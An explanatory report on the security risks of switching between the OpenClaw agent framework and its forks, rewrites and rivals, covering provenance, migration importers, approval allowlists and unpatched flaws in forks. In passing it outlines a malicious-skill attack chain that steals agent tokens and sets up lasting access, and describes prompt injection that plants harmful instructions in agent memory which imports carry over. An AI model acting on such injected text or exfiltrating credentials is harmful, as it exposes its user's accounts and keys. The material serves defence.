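# Trust and provenance when users switch between forks of agent software

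## Agent software, its forks and the alternatives to OpenClaw

An agent framework is software that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts, whereas a chatbot only returns text. The framework passes the model's output to tools that run commands, open files, browse the web and send messages, then returns the results to the model, which picks the next step. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project. People give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code.

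OpenClaw became popular at the end of January 2026. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent software (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), counts more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations that appeared within three months. A few reuse OpenClaw's code, many imitate it from scratch, and others exist only so that users will mistake them for something else. Anyone who tries another of these programs has to decide again whose code can access their files, accounts and keys.

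### What an agent can reach

OpenClaw connects a language model to the shell (the program that runs typed commands), the file system, a web browser and many messaging services. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a long-running process, named the Gateway, that passes requests between the model and the tools. The agent also needs secrets before it can do much for its owner. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists API keys (passwords that let one program use another company's service, here the language model), logins for the user's accounts, and local files.

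The agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, according to the *Case Study* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine, the agent can open any file that the account can open. Those files include the keys, login tokens and session data that OpenClaw stores, so anyone who takes over the agent gets every credential it uses.

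OpenClaw's developers do not regard this as a flaw. In their security documentation, they assume one trusted person per installation and, by default, let the agent run commands on the host machine without asking that person for approval. They describe this as an intentional choice about ease of use. The defaults are stricter for strangers: according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats must be on an allowlist. These restrictions keep outsiders from giving the agent orders but do little about software the user has installed.

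### Skills and plugins

Users can extend an agent with skills or plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, often with scripts, that an agent loads. Its main file is a text file named SKILL.md, which OpenClaw places in the model's context (the text the model reads before it acts) at the start of a session. A plugin is an add-on that runs as program code inside or beside the agent. Most OpenClaw users find skills on ClawHub, the project's public registry, where they can install what others have uploaded.

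A skill is unusual to assess because it may contain no program. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) contrast a software library, which supplies code for other programs to call, with a skill, which shapes the actions the agent selects and their order. They distinguish what the skill's text declares, what the host machine's policy permits, and what happens when the agent acts on the text. The same skill can therefore do different things on different machines, so reading its file is not enough to know what it can do. For example, an instruction to run a script works only on a host that allows commands.

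Plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, and OpenClaw's developers advise users to treat them as trusted code. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* also warns that installing or updating a plugin runs executable code, so a plugin can do harm before the user enables it. The developers give nearly the same advice about skill folders, partly because the agent can pick up a changed SKILL.md mid-session, on its next turn.

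An agent's user may not be the one who installs its extensions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes the defining feature of the new generation of agents as their ability to extend themselves, by fetching skills from a marketplace or changing their own code. Hermes Agent, OpenClaw's largest rival, also writes new skills for itself after it completes a long task.

### Why a bad install costs more

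An ordinary desktop program can do great harm too. On most personal computers it runs with the rights of the person who started it, and an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to an attacker) needs little more than that. An agent can do much more harm, partly because the user has gathered credentials in one place for it to use unattended. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off normal workstations.

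The same researchers describe a plausible compromise. An attacker publishes a malicious skill. A developer installs it because it seems to fit a task, or the agent installs it without human approval. The skill then gains access to the agent's stored tokens, settings and transcripts, and to the files that hold its standing instructions. With valid tokens, the attacker can act through the normal interfaces of mail or cloud services, where the activity often resembles the automation the user wanted. Finally, the attacker secures lasting access, for instance by scheduling a task or granting a new application permission to use the account.

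Removing a bad program from a computer does not revoke a permission it obtained in an online account or change a key that somebody has already copied. Microsoft therefore advises users to give the agent its own accounts, replace credentials regularly, and plan from the start for rebuilding the whole machine.

*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) draws on an interview with Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With a normal app, a person decides when to use a function, but OpenClaw selects skills and chains them together itself, so a small mistake in permissions can grow into something much more serious.

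### Five things that people call forks

Developers keep a project's code and history in a repository, usually on the hosting site GitHub. People use the word "fork" for at least five different relationships between repositories, and these give users very different grounds for trust.

A platform fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub creates in a user's account when they press the fork button. GitHub records the original repository as the copy's parent. The user may never change or run the copy. OpenClaw had 65,718 such forks on 26 March 2026, according to OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026), an analysis of public GitHub data.

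A hard fork is a copy of a project that its makers intend to continue separately, with their own maintainers (the people who can accept changes or publish releases). It starts with the original's code, so what reviewers learned about that code still applies at first, but less with each change. Li and colleagues describe TrustClaw as an OpenClaw fork that adds a sandbox and OAuth, a way to grant access to an account without sharing its password. They also list it as closed-source, so outsiders can't easily compare its code with OpenClaw's.

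Most of the well-known "OpenClaw forks" are rewrites, new programs that imitate another program's functions without using its code. Li and colleagues make this point about the most prominent early ones, and *Lightweight Variants*, a guide to small OpenClaw-like agents, warns that none of those it covers runs OpenClaw's skills, plugins or configuration file unchanged. Trust in OpenClaw is therefore not a reason to trust a rewrite's code. A rewrite's ancestry can also be hard to establish. Dragos (2026), in *OpenClaw Alternatives in 2026*, calls the agent PicoClaw a rewrite of another rewrite, nanobot, but *Lightweight Variants* describes it as written from scratch and only inspired by nanobot.

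A renamed project is the same code under a new name or address. OpenClaw, for example, was first called Clawdbot and then, for two days, Moltbot. TinyAGI, which coordinates teams of agents, used to be called TinyClaw, a name that an unrelated project also uses. A renamed project's old reputation carries over, provided that the new address belongs to the old maintainers.

A deceptive copy, or look-alike, is a repository, package, skill or website whose maker wants users to mistake it for another. It may contain all of the original's code, so users can't rely on the name or a quick look at the files to tell them apart. A shared name doesn't prove bad intent, and users can credit one program with another's testing even when nobody has tried to deceive them. For example, two projects are called IronClaw, one of them from the company NEAR AI. Claims about "432+ security tests" circulated for a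 while, and *Lightweight Variants* traces them to the other, much smaller project.

### Provenance and trust on first use

Provenance is evidence of where software came from, who made it and how they built it. A repository's history is weak evidence. An attestation is stronger, because it is a signed statement about a particular file, such as which source code and build system produced it. IMDA includes provenance in its test for a trusted skill. The skill should have source code that is open to inspection, a known publisher who maintains it, or verifiable build records, and preferably more than one of these.

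Users can check provenance to confirm that a program is the one a particular maker released, which is what anyone distributing a look-alike has to fake. Provenance doesn't establish that the program is safe, because a criminal can sign malware and publish an accurate record of how it was built. Xiong and Zhang observe that each signed record of this kind certifies something narrow, and that none certifies how the software behaves.

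Most people have no such evidence when they first encounter a project, so they rely on trust on first use, which means accepting an identity at first contact and afterwards checking only that it has not changed. The standard example is the remote-login tool SSH, which shows a server's unfamiliar fingerprint on the first connection and asks the user whether to continue, then on later connections gives a warning only if the fingerprint differs. This method works well against an impostor who arrives after first contact, but it gives no protection if the impostor was there from the start, because the user has already accepted the impostor's identity as genuine and later checks will keep confirming it.

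OpenClaw's plugin installer comes close to this pattern. It treats ClawHub and the project's own catalogue as trusted sources. It warns users before installing a plugin from a new source elsewhere, such as an arbitrary package or a downloaded archive, and later updates reuse the source the user chose. In unattended installations, the prompt is replaced by an override that, according to the documentation, "confirms provenance". The override confirms only that the operator has decided to trust the source, and adds no evidence about who wrote the code.

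Users who switch agents have to decide whether to trust a source they have no experience with. They usually have to do this several times, because the new program has its own repository, installer, maintainers and source of skills. Years of safe updates from the old project don't help them judge any of these.

### The OpenClaw family in 2026

After its final renaming on 29 January 2026, OpenClaw gained 60,000 GitHub stars in four days. A star is a public bookmark that any GitHub user can give. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and plans for a foundation to look after the project followed. Companies built their own versions, including Tencent's ClawPro and Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw, and researchers adapted the idea for experiments. ClawHub also grew. Xiong and Zhang reconstruct 33,399 skill listings for 20 March and count 65,175 on 22 June.

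The rewrites drew the most attention. OSSInsight examined four that had gathered 116,000 stars between them in eight weeks, and found a different complaint about OpenClaw behind each:

- nanobot, from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, promised code that one person could read. OSSInsight counted 5,551 lines in its core. The project's claim to be 99% smaller than OpenClaw held for the core alone, and with everything included the figure was nearer 89%.
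- ZeroClaw aimed at cheap hardware and claimed to need less than 5 MB of memory, a figure that OSSInsight did not verify.
- PicoClaw, from the Chinese hardware maker Sipeed, compiles to a single file for many kinds of processor.
- NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, a form of isolation from the rest of the machine, and invites users to customise the code.

The table gives OSSInsight's counts for 26 March and, in the last column, those that Dragos took from GitHub on 27 October.

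| Project | Language | Stars, March | Forks, March | Forks per star | Stars, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | 336,105 | 65,718 | 0.196 | 393,000 |
| nanobot | Python | 36,283 | 6,210 | 0.171 | 49,400 |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | 28,790 | 3,984 | 0.138 | 33,100 |
| PicoClaw | Go | 26,142 | 3,642 | 0.139 | 30,100 |
| NanoClaw | TypeScript | 25,489 | 8,778 | 0.344 | 31,000 |

NanoClaw had 8,778 forks and 25,489 stars, a fork-to-star ratio of 0.344. OpenClaw had 65,718 forks and 336,105 stars, a ratio of 0.196, so NanoClaw's ratio was about 1.76 times as high. OSSInsight took this as a sign that people were using NanoClaw as a base for their own assistants, and guessed that most of the copies would never contribute changes back. It also cautioned that people often fork a young project while following a tutorial or just to try it. By late April, Li and colleagues found some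 12,600 forks and 28,000 stars, a ratio of about 0.45. NanoClaw had gained more forks than stars in a month, which rules out a brief launch effect that ended in March, but we still can't tell from these counts how many of the copies anyone changed or ran.

Most of the stars that the four rewrites together had by October came in their first eight weeks. In the seven months after March they added about 27,000, less than a quarter of what they had collected in those eight weeks.

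By then the largest alternative was Hermes Agent, which OSSInsight had not covered. Nous Research, an AI laboratory in New York, launched it in February 2026, and interest picked up in late April and May. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* attributes the rise to releases that made the program easier to use and its self-improvement more reliable. Its abilities largely overlap with OpenClaw's, and it uses the same SKILL.md format. It differs mainly in how it organises memory and in the skills it writes for itself. On 27 October it had 257,000 stars, far more than the four rewrites combined.

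Development of other projects has stopped. OpenFang, which its makers called an operating system for agents, still has 18,200 stars but has had no release and no change to its main code since 12 May. Dragos, whose comparison includes a bot of his own, looked for a community fork to replace it and found that the leading ones had two stars each. An Android version of ZeroClaw is archived, and VibeClaw, which runs in a browser tab, has been inactive since April. Users of a dormant agent have a good reason to leave, since nobody is fixing its security flaws.

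NanoClaw's change of owner is more confusing because two guides name different previous owners. Its repository now belongs to an account named nanocoai. Dragos names the previous owner as qwibitai, which OSSInsight also used in March, and reports that the old address redirects to the new one but older installation guides no longer work. *Lightweight Variants* names gavrielc instead. Both may be right if the project moved more than once. Nothing suggests foul play, but a newcomer relying on these two guides cannot tell which account the project started in.

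### What shows that users really switch

Star and fork counts cannot be used to answer this, because neither falls when a person stops using a program. OpenFang's stars are an example. The counts are also a poor guide to how much a program is used. Li and colleagues compare OpenClaw with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. LangGraph had about 30,000 stars and 400 companies running it in production, while OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars and no Fortune 500 customers. That comparison concerns businesses, and OpenClaw is mostly a personal tool, but it shows how widely star counts and deployment can differ.

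Estimates of how many people use OpenClaw are rough. *Governance by Design* (2026) puts it at more than two million monthly users in March, an estimate inferred from GitHub traffic and package downloads. Li and colleagues report more than three million in April, and many of their adoption figures come from tracking websites. Download counts can exceed the number of users, because an automated system that reinstalls the software every night adds to the total each time. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention and do not use the number of skill listings as a count of active users.

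The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to many language models. It publishes how many tokens each application consumes (tokens here are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not login tokens). An early, undated copy of OpenRouter's *Personal Agents Rankings* lists OpenClaw at 797 billion tokens and Hermes Agent at 14 billion. *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use*, by Captain Jack Smith, gives daily figures for 26 May of 629 billion for Hermes Agent and 154 billion for OpenClaw. An autumn ranking on OpenRouter lists Hermes Agent at 1.75 trillion and OpenClaw at 488 billion, over an unstated period. Hermes Agent therefore overtook OpenClaw during the spring and has since used roughly three and a half to four times as many tokens, if the periods are comparable.

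OpenRouter's token totals are evidence that activity has shifted toward Hermes Agent, although OpenClaw still has more stars. They are much weaker evidence that people switched from one to the other. OpenRouter covers only applications that opt in to tracking, and it leaves out users who run a model at home or pay a model company directly. Hermes Agent may also need more tokens for the same work, as some of its users have complained. Its total also includes new users who never used OpenClaw.

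Other signs are indirect. Hermes Agent, ZeroClaw, NullClaw and OpenFang all shipped tools for importing an OpenClaw setup, so their developers evidently expected OpenClaw users to switch. Work on OpenClaw itself slowed at about the time its rival rose. Xiong and Zhang count 16,832 commits (recorded changes to the code) in May and 7,124 in June. This drop is weak evidence that users left in large numbers, because commits measure developers' activity rather than use, June still had more than three times as many commits as December, and ClawHub kept growing, reaching 68,096 listings by mid-July.

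The evidence for switching is thin. OpenRouter counts tokens and OSSInsight counts clicks, but neither follows a person from one agent to another. A survey of users or a published count of completed imports would be much better evidence. The gap matters less for security than for market share, because someone who tries a second agent for one evening and goes back to OpenClaw has still run a stranger's installer, and has probably given it a key or a login.

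## What a user carries over when changing agents

A person who switches agents usually has a setup worth keeping, including saved preferences, keys, skills, and a list of commands the old agent may run without asking. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent each offer a tool that imports the other's setup, so users don't have to rebuild it by hand. These tools also carry over trust decisions that the user made for a different program, perhaps months earlier.

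### Hermes Agent's import from OpenClaw

Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* lists what Hermes Agent's official import plugin reads and where each item ends up. On a fresh installation, the setup program looks for an OpenClaw folder, including one under the old names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and offers to install the plugin and import what it finds. Existing Hermes Agent users can install the plugin themselves.

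The importer first reads the OpenClaw folder and shows a full preview without changing anything. If an item would collide with something already in Hermes Agent, the importer refuses to continue unless the user has chosen to overwrite. Once the user confirms, it saves a backup of the Hermes folder and then copies the data:

- **Persona:** the file that describes the agent's character, unchanged.
- **Memory:** long-term memory, daily notes and the user's profile, which it splits into entries and merges with any that Hermes Agent already has.
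- **Skills:** everything in four OpenClaw locations (the workspace, the managed skills folder, a personal folder shared across projects, and a project-level folder). All of them land in a single folder named openclaw-imports.
- **Tool servers:** the settings for programs or web services that offer the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For a local server, these include the command that starts it.
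- **Command allowlist:** the patterns for commands that the user approved in advance.
- **Permitted senders:** the people who may give the agent orders through Telegram, Discord, Slack and other chat apps.

The importer copies the workspace instructions file only if the user names a destination for it. Items without a direct equivalent go into a dated archive folder for manual review, and Hermes Agent doesn't act on them. These include scheduled tasks, webhooks, plugin settings and the settings for OpenClaw's skill registry. The user therefore has to decide again whether to trust plugins but not skills, even though OpenClaw's developers advise treating both as trusted code.

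### Approval settings and the allowlist

The imported settings also determine which commands the new agent may run without the user's approval. Hermes Agent checks each command against a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion, and Nous Research's *Security* describes three ways of handling a match. In "manual" mode, the user has to approve the command. In "smart" mode, the default, a second language model approves the command, denies it or passes the question to the user. In "off" mode, the command runs unless it is on a short blocklist of catastrophic commands or the user has explicitly forbidden it. This mode also lets a tool server marked as untrusted make changes without prompting the user.

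The importer turns OpenClaw's "always" into "manual", leaves "smart" as it is, and turns "auto" into "off". The last translation is worth checking, because OpenClaw also uses "auto" for something much stricter. In the June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, "auto" runs allowlisted commands directly and sends all others to an automatic reviewer and then, if necessary, to a person. That is closer to Hermes Agent's "smart" than to its "off".

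OpenClaw stores the stricter "auto" value in tools.exec.mode, but the importer reads approvals.exec.mode, so the import does not necessarily switch off approvals for everyone who used "auto". The mapping has no entry for tools.exec.mode, so it is also unclear what happens to a user who blocked all commands on the host by setting it to "deny". Users can check both outcomes by reading the approval mode in Hermes Agent's configuration after the import.

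An allowlist works differently after a user switches from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent. OpenClaw's "allowlist" mode blocks every command that isn't on the list. Hermes Agent runs ordinary commands whether or not they are listed, and uses the list only to let dangerous commands run without approval. A user who built a strict list in OpenClaw may therefore believe that it still restricts the agent, when it now only removes approval prompts.

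OpenClaw keeps a separate list of approvals for each agent, so that one agent's approvals don't apply to another. An entry can also be limited to particular arguments, for example to let Python run only one named script. Nous Research describes merging the patterns and removing duplicates, but doesn't say whether these limits survive. Even an identical entry may have a different effect in Hermes Agent, which compares it with the text of the command, while OpenClaw compares it with the program's name or location.

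Hermes Agent loads the command allowlist when it starts and approves matching commands in all later sessions without asking the user. Nous Research warns that an entry deleted during a session can still apply until the agent restarts.

People allowed to message the agent may also gain more access after the switch. In a comparison of the two programs, OpenClaw (2026) notes that its own software can limit what each person may do, while Hermes Agent trusts everyone it admits on a given messaging service equally and can let them use tools that include the shell. A colleague with a limited role in OpenClaw could therefore be able to do more after the import. OpenClaw's developers are describing a rival, but they identify the exact version of its source code that they reviewed in August.

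### When the keys come along

By default, the importer does not copy API keys, even if the user chooses the preset named "full". With the user's consent, it looks for them in four places in the OpenClaw folder and copies those on a fixed list of ten. The list covers model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the speech service ElevenLabs, and the Telegram bot token. The guide also maps a Brave search key and tokens for Discord and Slack, which are not on that list, so the preview is a more reliable way to see which credentials will move.

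Someone who imports from OpenClaw later has to ask for API keys to be included, but during first-time setup that option is already on for a user who answers yes to "Import your setup from OpenClaw?", according to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*. The user still sees a preview and a final confirmation, but has to notice the keys and object to stop them from being copied. The importer also supports three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but never copies API keys from them.

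Nous Research has changed its default for migrating API keys before. Its first guide, *Migrating from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent* (2026), dates from 12 March, when the full preset still included the keys automatically. A later copy of the documentation, hosted on Mintlify, also lists API keys as part of an ordinary interactive migration. Nous Research then made the keys optional, an idea it took from OpenClaw's importer, along with refusing to proceed on conflicts, making a backup, and removing secrets from reports.

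An import that leaves out the keys can still carry over permissions. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* describes an earlier guided version of the tool, in which the agent was to recommend the cautious "user-data only" option to anyone unsure. That option still included the skills and the command allowlist.

### OpenClaw's import from Hermes Agent

OpenClaw's *Migrating from Hermes* describes a similar import in the other direction. OpenClaw copies the persona and workspace instructions, appends the memory to its own files, and copies skills with their supporting files. It also imports tool servers, but asks for consent before including their literal environment variables and headers, which often contain keys. If it can't translate a filter that withheld some of a server's tools from the agent, it imports the server but leaves it off until the user writes a new filter.

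OpenClaw archives plugins, past sessions, scheduled tasks, tool-server tokens and pairing records without loading them, because formats and "trust assumptions can drift between systems". It loads skills, although the same reasoning applies to them. The guide doesn't include the command allowlist among the imported items. For imports from Claude, OpenClaw's *Migrate* states that the program does not copy broad allowlists.

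| | OpenClaw to Hermes Agent | Hermes Agent to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Preview before changes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup of the new agent's data | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, and OpenClaw verifies it; skipping it takes two separate options |
| Conflict with existing data | Refuses unless told to overwrite | Refuses unless told to overwrite |
| Keys in an ordinary import | Only if the user asks for them | Prompt with "yes" preselected |
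| Keys in first-time setup | Included after a general "yes" | Only with separate consent |
| Skills | Copied and loaded | Copied and loaded |
| Command allowlist | Merged | Not among the listed items |
| Plugins | Settings archived | Archived |

Neither program is more cautious in every respect. OpenClaw preselects "yes", which makes it easy to hand over keys in an ordinary import, and its list of supported credentials has more than 40 names. According to an earlier version of its guide, OpenClaw users had to add an option to import any keys. But OpenClaw seems to carry over fewer permissions to run commands.

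The shared safeguards mainly protect users from losing data. A backup lets them restore the new agent's folder, but it can't retrieve a key that a malicious skill has already sent to someone. The preview is more useful for security, but only if the user can recognise suspicious items.

### Old skills and memories in a new agent

Nous Research's *Skills System* describes how Hermes Agent scans skills that users install through its own Skills Hub for signs of data theft, hidden instructions to the model and destructive commands. A "dangerous" verdict blocks installation even if the user tries to force it. When a skill is installed, Hermes Agent records its source address, the scanner's version and findings, and a hash of the contents (a fingerprint that changes if any file does). It can later scan the skill again or compare it with the publisher's current copy. Hermes Agent ignores skills that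 come with a coding project until the user trusts the project, and scans them again whenever their contents change.

The documentation doesn't say whether any of this applies to imported skills. The migration guides mention no scan during the import and don't say that the importer keeps a skill's source or version. *Skills System* doesn't mention the openclaw-imports folder. Its update and audit functions are for skills from the Skills Hub, so they probably don't cover imported ones, and the user would have no recorded hash for pinning. The code may do more than the guides describe. OpenClaw's guides don't answer these questions either for skills imported from Hermes Agent.

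As far as the documentation shows, a skill that a user accepted in OpenClaw carries over to Hermes Agent without a second decision by the user or a new check. It may also be able to do more there if Hermes Agent allows a command that OpenClaw blocked. If the skill was downloaded, the user can delete the imported copy and reinstall it through the Skills Hub, which also offers skills from ClawHub. Reinstalling adds a scan and a record of the source, but it fetches the publisher's current version, which may differ from the one the user had.

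Imported text also needs attention, because an agent's memory influences what it does later. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw-migration* (2026), an April audit of the migration skill, rated the skill medium risk, partly because its script reads stored keys, which any such tool must do to copy them. The audit also found that the script replaced product names in the persona and memory files but did not otherwise clean the text. This leaves room for prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. If a web page had tricked the old agent into remembering a harmful instruction, the import would pass it on to the new one.

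Such an entry is also harder to trace after the move. OpenClaw's August comparison reports that Hermes Agent stores its built-in memories as plain text entries with no link to the session they came from, whereas OpenClaw records their origin.

Users also have to judge the source of the import tool. Someone uploaded a copy of the migration skill to the ClawHub registry, whose review, *Openclaw Migration*, found no source repository or homepage for it. The reviewers called this a gap in provenance and "not proof of malicious behavior". They also noticed that the script could copy six kinds of credentials, though its description named only the Telegram token. The official skill's description had the same omission, so outdated documentation is a more likely explanation than deceit. Users can avoid the question by getting the importer from Nous Research, whose software they are about to run anyway.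 Whichever copy they use, ClawHub advises them to review old skills and allowlist entries, since these could give Hermes Agent access that they have not considered recently.

### One switch, worked through

Suppose a user has ten OpenClaw skills, an allowlist and four keys that are on the importer's list (one each for Anthropic, OpenRouter and ElevenLabs, plus a Telegram bot token). The user installs Hermes Agent on the same computer, accepts the import during first-time setup and confirms the preview. No names conflict.

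| Item | In Hermes Agent | In the old OpenClaw folder | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten skills | Ten copies, ready for the next session | Ten originals | Delete unused ones, reinstall downloaded ones through the Skills Hub, read the rest |
| Four keys | Four copies | Four originals | Create new keys for Hermes Agent, then revoke the old ones |
| Allowlist | Merged into the new configuration | Original list | Remove entries that are too broad or no longer needed, then restart |
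| Approval mode | Translated value | Original value | Make sure that it is not "off" by accident |
| Persona and memory | Copies | Originals | Look for instructions the user did not write |
| Tool servers | Copied settings | Original settings | Remove unused servers and look for keys in their settings |
| Permitted senders | Copied lists | Original lists | Remove anyone who should not have full access |
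| Plugins and scheduled tasks | At most archived settings, inactive | Still active if OpenClaw is running | Stop OpenClaw and recreate only what is needed |

The import leaves OpenClaw's data in place, so the computer now stores each key at least twice. If one of the ten skills is malicious, it can act through both agents. Nous Research provides a cleanup function for the old folder, but according to a copy of the code on a third-party server, the function renames the folder instead of deleting it, which leaves the keys inside.

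Deleting the folder removes those copies, but the old keys work until the user revokes them with the companies that issued them. The easiest order is to create the new keys, test them in Hermes Agent, and then revoke the old ones. The user should stop OpenClaw before importing, because Telegram, Discord and Slack allow only one active connection per bot token, and two agents sharing a token can disconnect each other.

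Anyone who wants to keep both agents should give each its own keys, so that revoking one agent's access leaves the other working. OpenClaw tells users who import a login from Hermes Agent to sign in again in one of the two programs, rather than let both keep renewing the same login.

### How small risks add up

The import saves the user some decisions, but a switch still involves several first contacts with unfamiliar sources. These might be the new project's website, its repository, a ready-made container image, two new skills and a tool server. Let p be the chance of picking an impostor in any one of these choices. The chance of choosing correctly is then 1 − p, and the chance of choosing correctly n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that the choices are independent. The chance of picking at least one impostor is therefore:

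1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 6, this gives 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9%. Three switches with six such choices each would give 16.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p for people who change agents. The proportion of malicious skills in a registry can't be used as p, because users don't pick skills at random.

Independence is also an assumption, and often a poor one, because a fake website can link to a fake repository and a fake installer, so one mistake leads to the next. If each of the six choices carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one impostor is between 1% and 6%. It is 1% if the mistakes always happen together, though an affected user would then have six impostors, and 6% if no two ever happen together.

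The risks are also unlikely to be equal. If five choices carry a risk of 0.1% each and the sixth carries a risk of 10%, the total is about 10.4%, almost all of it from the sixth. The user would gain far more from checking or dropping the sixth source than from rechecking the other five.

The same calculation applies to imported skills, although the user chose them earlier. If each of the ten skills in the example also had a 1% chance of being an impostor, the old setup had a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. Combined with the six new choices, importing them raises the chance for Hermes Agent to 14.9%. For a user who imports nothing and installs no replacements, it stays at 5.9%.

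## What a fork inherits from its parent

A user who avoids every impostor can still end up with insecure software. A fork begins as a copy of its parent's code, including flaws that nobody has found yet. When the parent project later fixes one, the fork remains vulnerable until someone merges the fix into it or, if the two versions differ too much, adapts the fix by hand, which developers call porting.

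When a parent project publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the same flaw in forks that haven't applied it. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) calls a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched a one-day vulnerability. Its main example is PANDA, a program-analysis tool that began as a hard fork of the machine emulator QEMU and has been developed separately for more than a decade. QEMU's developers fixed a high-severity flaw that PANDA had inherited, but PANDA still lacked the fix when the researchers looked. Vulnerability databases did not flag PANDA because they tracked the flaw only through QEMU's own history.

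A rewrite shares no code with the original, so it avoids flaws of this kind, but its developers can repeat the same design mistake. This has happened within OpenClaw, whose developers wrote the connection to each chat service separately. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* traces 13 advisories (public notices of security flaws) to connections that identified senders by a name the sender could change instead of the permanent ID assigned by the chat service. The connections to Telegram, Discord, Matrix and several other services had this problem. Anyone rewriting OpenClaw for the same services could easily repeat it.

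### OpenClaw's security advisories

The same study counts 470 advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, while developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came in March and early April. The researchers assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system:

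| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Link the other parts and check who may use them | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | Receive messages and check their senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | Pass the model's requests to the browser, files and other tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a closed-off environment | 39 | 8.3% |
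| Plugin and skill distribution | Installs and loads extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Four other parts | Include the model's context and links between agents | 17 | 3.6% |

The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical advisories and 47 of high severity.

A month later the total was 602, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They downloaded every advisory that OpenClaw published on GitHub from 31 January to 15 May. To test code scanners, they needed the code as it stood just before each fix. They excluded 130 advisories whose fixes they could not identify and another 26 that involved no JavaScript or TypeScript they could scan. Of the 446 that remained, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common type was authorisation bypass (77 cases), in which someone gets around a check on what they are allowed to do.

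If the two totals are comparable, OpenClaw published 132 advisories in the month after 15 April, or about four a day, down from six a day before.

Researchers have examined OpenClaw unusually closely, so these counts don't show that it is less secure than its rivals. They also don't give the number of flaws in any fork, which depends on when its makers copied the code and what they changed. A fork made in June should start with the fixes published by then, but one made in early February probably contains many flaws that researchers found later. By mid-May, the maintainers of a February fork would have had several hundred advisories to check against their own code.

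Scanning the code is not an adequate substitute for this work. Zhang and colleagues tried two widely used scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on 217 of the later advisories. Together, they flagged a file involved in the fix in only 31% of cases. With rules written for agents, Semgrep reached 67% and CodeQL 75%. But when the researchers checked 50 of the warnings these rules produced on OpenClaw's current code, only six were real problems.

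### How long fixes take to reach forks

Many forks never receive security fixes. Lefeuvre and colleagues started with 7,162 repositories that had a history of known vulnerabilities and traced the affected code through a public archive of software history. They found 2.2 million forks with potentially vulnerable changes of their own, about 1.7 million of which still appeared to lack a fix in their latest version. Because most forks have few users, the researchers narrowed the search to active forks with more than 100 stars and to flaws of at least high severity. They then checked 195 fork-flaw pairs by hand, covering 41 forks.

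The fix really was missing in 135 of the 195 cases, or 69%. Two forks supplied more than half of the sample, and without them the figure was 60%. A missing fix doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the researchers did not test whether one could. They contacted the maintainers and received 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the problem. The maintainers of Sony's Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days, but most who replied said they lacked the resources to keep up with upstream.

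Even well-run forks fall behind their parents on security fixes. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers almost ten years of fixes that Neovim, a popular text editor, took from its parent, Vim. Neovim had ported 134 fixes for Vim's 175 recorded vulnerabilities. One high-severity flaw stayed in Neovim for 64 days after its public disclosure, although a working demonstration of the attack was available online.

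Financial incentives don't guarantee fast fixes. In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022) found that cryptocurrencies built from Bitcoin's code were less rigorous than Bitcoin about fixing shared flaws. The researchers recommend that anyone who finds a flaw tell the forks privately before publishing it. *BlockScope* (2022) also measured patch delays in forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum.

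The delays are longest when a project copies files without keeping a link to their source. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,314 changes in which developers copied code with a known vulnerability into another project. In a separate sample of 690,500 copying events, only 4.3% had a usable record of where the files came from, and 2.0% had a record of the version.

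| Fixes studied | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Vim's security fixes in Neovim | Median of 37 days; more than three months for over a quarter | Pan and colleagues |
| Six Ethereum fixes in its forks | About half within 100 days, more than 80% within 200 | *BlockScope* |
| Bitcoin's fixes in six forks | Four of the six released fewer than 20% within 200 days | *BlockScope* |
| Vulnerable files copied during fork maintenance | Median of 508 days | He and colleagues |
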